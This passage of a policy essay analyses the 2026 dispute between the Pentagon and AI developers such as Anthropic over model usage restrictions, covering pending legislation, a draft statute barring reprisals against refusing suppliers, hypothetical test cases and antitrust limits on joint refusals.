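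The committee listed the amendment in a package of more than forty, on subjects including antimony mining and veterans' spouses. Committees generally use such packages for amendments that neither party opposes. The amendment's one-sentence summary mentioned notice, a chance to respond and reports to Congress, but not the ban on excluding companies for refusing terms. That omission may have made the amendment easier to accept. It is uncertain whether the bill the House later passed contains the amendment.

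The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800 by 44 votes to 12 (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate version had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

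Other bills would restrict the disputed military uses directly. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, on 17 March. It would bar the Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons or to carry out domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). It would also require human judgment and supervision when autonomous weapons kill. The Lobby News' *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no Republican sponsor and no companion bill in the House. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would go further by forbidding the Department to use AI to target nuclear weapons or to develop offensive fully autonomous weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

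Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected the Senate's defence bill to include her text. The Armed Services Committee instead mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's text would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills.

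All of these bills concern what the Department does with AI, not how it treats a supplier that refuses its demands. Even if Congress passed every one, the Department could still use Section 4713 against a company that rejected a contract term.

### A draft statute

A law that covered the whole dispute would have to answer the questions that divided the courts in 2026. One possible draft would provide that:

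1. The law covers any federal request that an American company supply an AI model, change it, or accept a contract term for it.
2. The company may refuse for any reason. Once an agency is using its model, however, the company must give 180 days' notice before withdrawing it.
3. No agency may respond to a refusal by designating or debarring the company, banning its products across the government, delaying its licences or clearances, or pressing others to stop dealing with it. An agency may always buy from someone else or end its own contract.
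4. If the refusal contributed to one of the forbidden measures, the agency must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the measure anyway.
5. The federal trial court in Washington hears every such case.
6. The company receives an unclassified summary of the grounds. The judge and the company's security-cleared lawyers see the classified evidence.
7. The judge can cancel the measure. If the company refused in order to keep a usage restriction, the judge can also award compensation up to a fixed limit.
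8. In an emergency the agency may exclude the company first and explain within three days, but the exclusion ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it.

**Demands and refusals.** Congress could list the uses that a company may decline to support. Officials would find a list easier to apply, but the parties would argue about what "mass surveillance" means, and the list would miss any use that Congress had not thought of. The Whitesides amendment protects any American company, whatever it sells, so judges would not have to decide what counts as an AI model, but suppliers of boots and trucks could also sue.

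The law must also specify whether the government can still issue compulsory orders to AI companies. If it left the Defense Production Act alone, the Department could respond to every refusal with an order. If it exempted AI companies from the Act, the government would lose a power it has over almost every other industry. A compromise would let an order override a usage restriction only if the President found in writing that no other supplier could meet the need.

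Liccardo's approach would protect only refusals that reduce a risk to citizens, so a judge would have to decide whether the company's safety concern was genuine. The draft avoids that inquiry, as the Weldon Amendment does for hospitals, so it also protects companies that are only haggling over price. This drawback is smaller than it seems, because the government has no good reason to label a company a security risk for asking too much money.

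The notice period matches the 180 days the Department gave its own components to remove Claude. A longer period would reassure commanders, but it would keep a company working longer for a customer it no longer trusts.

The law would have to define which reprisals it forbids. A general ban on "discrimination" would cover reprisals that nobody has thought of yet, but it would also give most losing bidders grounds to sue, since most have objected to some term. A list of forbidden reprisals would be more predictable but would leave gaps. The draft omits investigations, for example, because a company that expected one could otherwise protect itself by first refusing a contract term. That omission could let officials use investigations to punish companies that refuse.

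The burden of proof comes from the whistleblower statutes. Congress could instead keep the *Mt. Healthy* test, which requires less proof from the government. Under the stricter whistleblower standard, the Department might have to keep a developer eligible despite a possible security threat. For example, a developer might refuse a term in March, and in April the Department might find suspicious but inconclusive signs that someone has tampered with an update. The Department would still be free not to buy from the developer.

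The draft would send all of a company's claims to a single trial court, so the company would not need two parallel cases like Anthropic's. A trial court can hear witnesses and order officials to hand over their emails, while the D.C. Circuit, where Section 4713 cases start now, mostly relies on the record the agency gives it. However, starting in the D.C. Circuit is faster because it skips the trial court stage. Letting companies sue in any federal district would be more convenient for them but would encourage them to look for a friendly judge.

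A company with a good claim can lose because the evidence is secret. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors said the Navy had withheld information they needed to build a stealth aircraft. The courts could not examine that claim without exposing state secrets, so the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could recover money from the other. Under the draft, a government that refused to show its evidence even to the judge would fail to meet its burden and lose. It might then have to either expose a source or keep a supplier it distrusts.

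Lawyers with security clearances are only a partial answer, because the government decides who gets a clearance and can suspend it, as the law firms found in 2025. The surveillance court already has a panel of outside experts who can hold clearances, and Congress could create a similar panel for these cases. But a company would not choose its advocate and could not fully consult them.

Cancelling a designation is the simplest remedy and can work quickly. After the March injunction, the General Services Administration restored Anthropic to its catalogue and its AI service for agencies, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

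Compensation is harder to design. Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. Most of the losses Anthropic claims came from other customers. A judge would struggle to estimate those losses, because Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May and it is hard to say what it would have earned otherwise. A limit of twice the value of the lost government contracts, chiefly the $200 million agreement with the Department of War, would have capped Anthropic's compensation at about $400 million, which is far less than it says it lost but large enough to make an agency's lawyers careful.

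The law would also have to settle who pays when a company wins in court. The Treasury normally pays judgments against the government from a standing fund, so the officials responsible may barely notice. Since 2002, agencies have had to repay that fund when they lose discrimination or whistleblower cases brought by their employees. Congress could apply the same rule to reprisals against AI companies, though the money would come out of the defence budget. Making officials pay personally, as the Religious Freedom Restoration Act allows, would deter reprisals more strongly but might also discourage an honest official from acting on a real threat.

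The emergency clause takes its three-day deadline from Whitesides and adds a 30-day expiry. With that expiry, the exclusion of 3 March would have lapsed on 2 April unless the Department had persuaded a judge to extend it. A short limit helps a company whose customers are leaving, but a judge would have to assess the threat in a few weeks, possibly during a war.

### Four test cases

The first case is a developer that openly forbids the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. The Department may reject its bid and buy Grok instead. If the Department designates the developer under Section 4713, the draft seems to protect the developer but leaves a loophole. The Department will say that it acted because of a risk, and that the refusal merely revealed the risk. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning in September.

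The draft therefore needs another sentence providing that a company's insistence on a usage restriction is not by itself evidence that it will sabotage or withdraw its product. The sentence should not cover every refusal, because a vendor that won't let the Department test its updates gives the Department good reason to worry.

Suppose a vendor runs its model in its own cloud, learns that soldiers are using it in a way the contract forbids, and switches it off during an evacuation. The draft would not protect this vendor, because the vendor gave no notice. The Whitesides amendment might, since the vendor could say it was "exercising" a contractual right, but few members of Congress would want that result.

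The case is harder if the vendor discovers that the model has started to misidentify targets, because a rule that makes the vendor keep it running for 180 days could kill people. The best solution is probably to require the vendor to warn the commander immediately and let the commander decide whether to switch the model off, with the government liable for what happens next, although the vendor may understand the fault much better than the commander does.

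In the third case, a developer rejects an "all lawful uses" term on stated grounds of conscience, then privately offers to accept it for another $50 million. Under the draft, a judge could still cancel a designation but would award no compensation, because the developer was seeking a higher price rather than trying to keep the restriction. The evidence will sometimes be less clear. For example, a developer might honestly say that a new use is unsafe until it has done $50 million of testing. A judge could ask for the testing budget to check that claim.

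The last case is a sole supplier, as Anthropic was on the Department's classified network in February 2026. Under the draft, the Department could not punish the supplier, but could compel it to supply the model without the restriction if the President made the required finding. The companies with the most valuable models would therefore have the weakest right to refuse. Congress could limit the order by ending it once a substitute was available. The Department signed agreements with Anthropic's rivals about two months after the February deadline, though putting a model into service takes longer than signing an agreement. Alternatively, Congress could let even a sole supplier refuse, but then one company's board could decide what the whole military may do with the technology.

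### The argument from democratic control

That possibility troubles the Department's supporters. They argue from three premises to a conclusion about punishment, and most of their argument is sound.

The argument starts from the premise that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight. The Pentagon said in March that it would "not allow a vendor to insert itself into the chain of command", according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026). Thayer thinks "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, not companies seeking a profit. Anthropic had accepted this premise.

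But members of Congress are elected too, so the premise supports legislation at least as well as it supports a Secretary's demand. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) asks whether the executive, companies or Congress should set the limits on military AI. Rep. Sam Liccardo responded to the Department's promise to follow the law by saying that "there is no law", in a speech his office published in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026).

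The next premise, that a usage restriction gives a company a veto over those officials, holds only if they have no other supplier. Anthropic's terms had no effect on what the Department did with ChatGPT. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft, told reporters it expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any single model. The premise was closer to the truth on the classified network in February, and the draft's compulsory order is meant for that situation.

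The third premise, that soldiers need suppliers they can rely on, is the hardest to answer. Former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, did not fully answer it in their March letter to Congress. They wrote that the government should use supply-chain powers against companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow, rather than against "American innovators operating transparently under the rule of law". That is a good argument about the purpose of Section 3252, but a commander could accept all of it and still not want to use Claude.

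The trade groups address reliability more directly. TechNet and its allies told the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk, leaving the military with fewer suppliers. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, also thought the designation would make it harder for the military to get the best technology. So far the evidence is against these predictions, at least for large companies, eight of which had signed agreements with the Department by May. Smaller firms may have decided not to bid, but they are hard to count.

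An openly stated restriction makes a supplier more predictable, because the buyer can plan around it. If the government punishes companies for stating their limits, others will say less about their concerns, including faults in their models.

These premises justify buying from another company and, in a real shortage, compelling supply. They don't support the conclusion of the Department's supporters that the government must be free to punish a refusal. Liccardo conceded that the Pentagon may ignore a vendor's advice or choose a competitor. Punishment adds only deterrence, which may well work, but it would enforce contract terms that Congress never required.

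Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic against the designation in the D.C. Circuit, including one from the law professor Rozenshtein and another from 149 former judges and a legal advocacy group. Only Thayer's supported the government. The government won anyway, and the number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right.

Supporters of a protective law should also accept that it would cover restrictions they dislike. For example, a developer could forbid using its model to send weapons to an ally under attack, and the Department could not punish the developer for that.

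### Limiting the uses by law

If Congress prohibited a use, an "all lawful uses" term would no longer include it, and no company would have to refuse it. The prohibition would apply equally to every supplier and to any model the Department built itself. It would also meet the democratic objection, because elected legislators would have set the limit.

Legislating on autonomous weapons also seems politically easier than banning retaliation against companies. Liccardo's ban on retaliation failed on a party-line vote, while the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted Reed and Coons's language on autonomous weapons in its bill.

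That language would forbid little. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in the Department's directive, though the rules on supervision and fail-safes would make it more specific. Liang reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite that directive. The main use of a statute would therefore be to stop the Department from weakening the rules on its own. The House bill would not do this, because it would require the Department to update the directive but let it decide most of the details. Responsible Statecraft quotes a critic, González, who calls it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI.

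Anthropic could probably have accepted a term tied to a clear ban on mass surveillance. The Senate text would less clearly satisfy the company, because it allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews.

Limits on use would also be hard to enforce, because much of the use would be classified and the Department's own lawyers would initially decide whether it was legal. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* argues that company restrictions are essential while "meaningful legal and oversight mechanisms" are missing. A ban without inspections would not fill that gap or help with the next dispute, which may concern a use that nobody in Congress has considered. Congress could sensibly pass both limits on use and protection for companies that refuse, though the limits would make the protection less important.

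### Why companies cannot agree to refuse together

Without a law, a company that alone refuses a government demand can lose the sale to a rival that accepts it. In its April agreement for classified work, for example, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The leading developers could in theory remove this risk by agreeing to insist on the same two restrictions.

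Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A close precedent, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), also involved a government customer. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The lawyers called the boycott a political protest that would improve their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court held that it was illegal price-fixing regardless of its purpose.

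AI companies would have a better case because they would not be asking for more money. A judge might weigh the agreement's effects on competition instead of automatically ruling it illegal. Even then, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court said they could not justify the agreement by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

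The penalties include a criminal fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for executives. Anyone the agreement injures can also sue for three times their losses. The federal government can bring such a suit as a customer and can also prosecute, so companies that jointly refused the Department would give the government strong legal means to use against them.

A recent lawsuit suggests that AI companies need to be cautious about agreeing to refuse government demands together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case may fail because public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. Competitors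 may reach the same view independently. A signed pact to refuse the Pentagon would give such plaintiffs the evidence of agreement they usually lack.

Without a pact, each company can still adopt and publish its own restrictions, which rivals may copy. Companies can also lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of the government since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Employees of OpenAI and Google used a similar freedom when they filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

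The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that help national defence, but the government has to sponsor the agreement, and it is unlikely to sponsor one to refuse its own demands. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

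An antitrust exemption for sharing test results or describing dangerous uses would do little harm, but one for joint refusals would be much harder to defend. The Department could replace Anthropic because competitors were willing to sell. If all the companies had promised to refuse the same use, they would have had the veto over military operations that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking.
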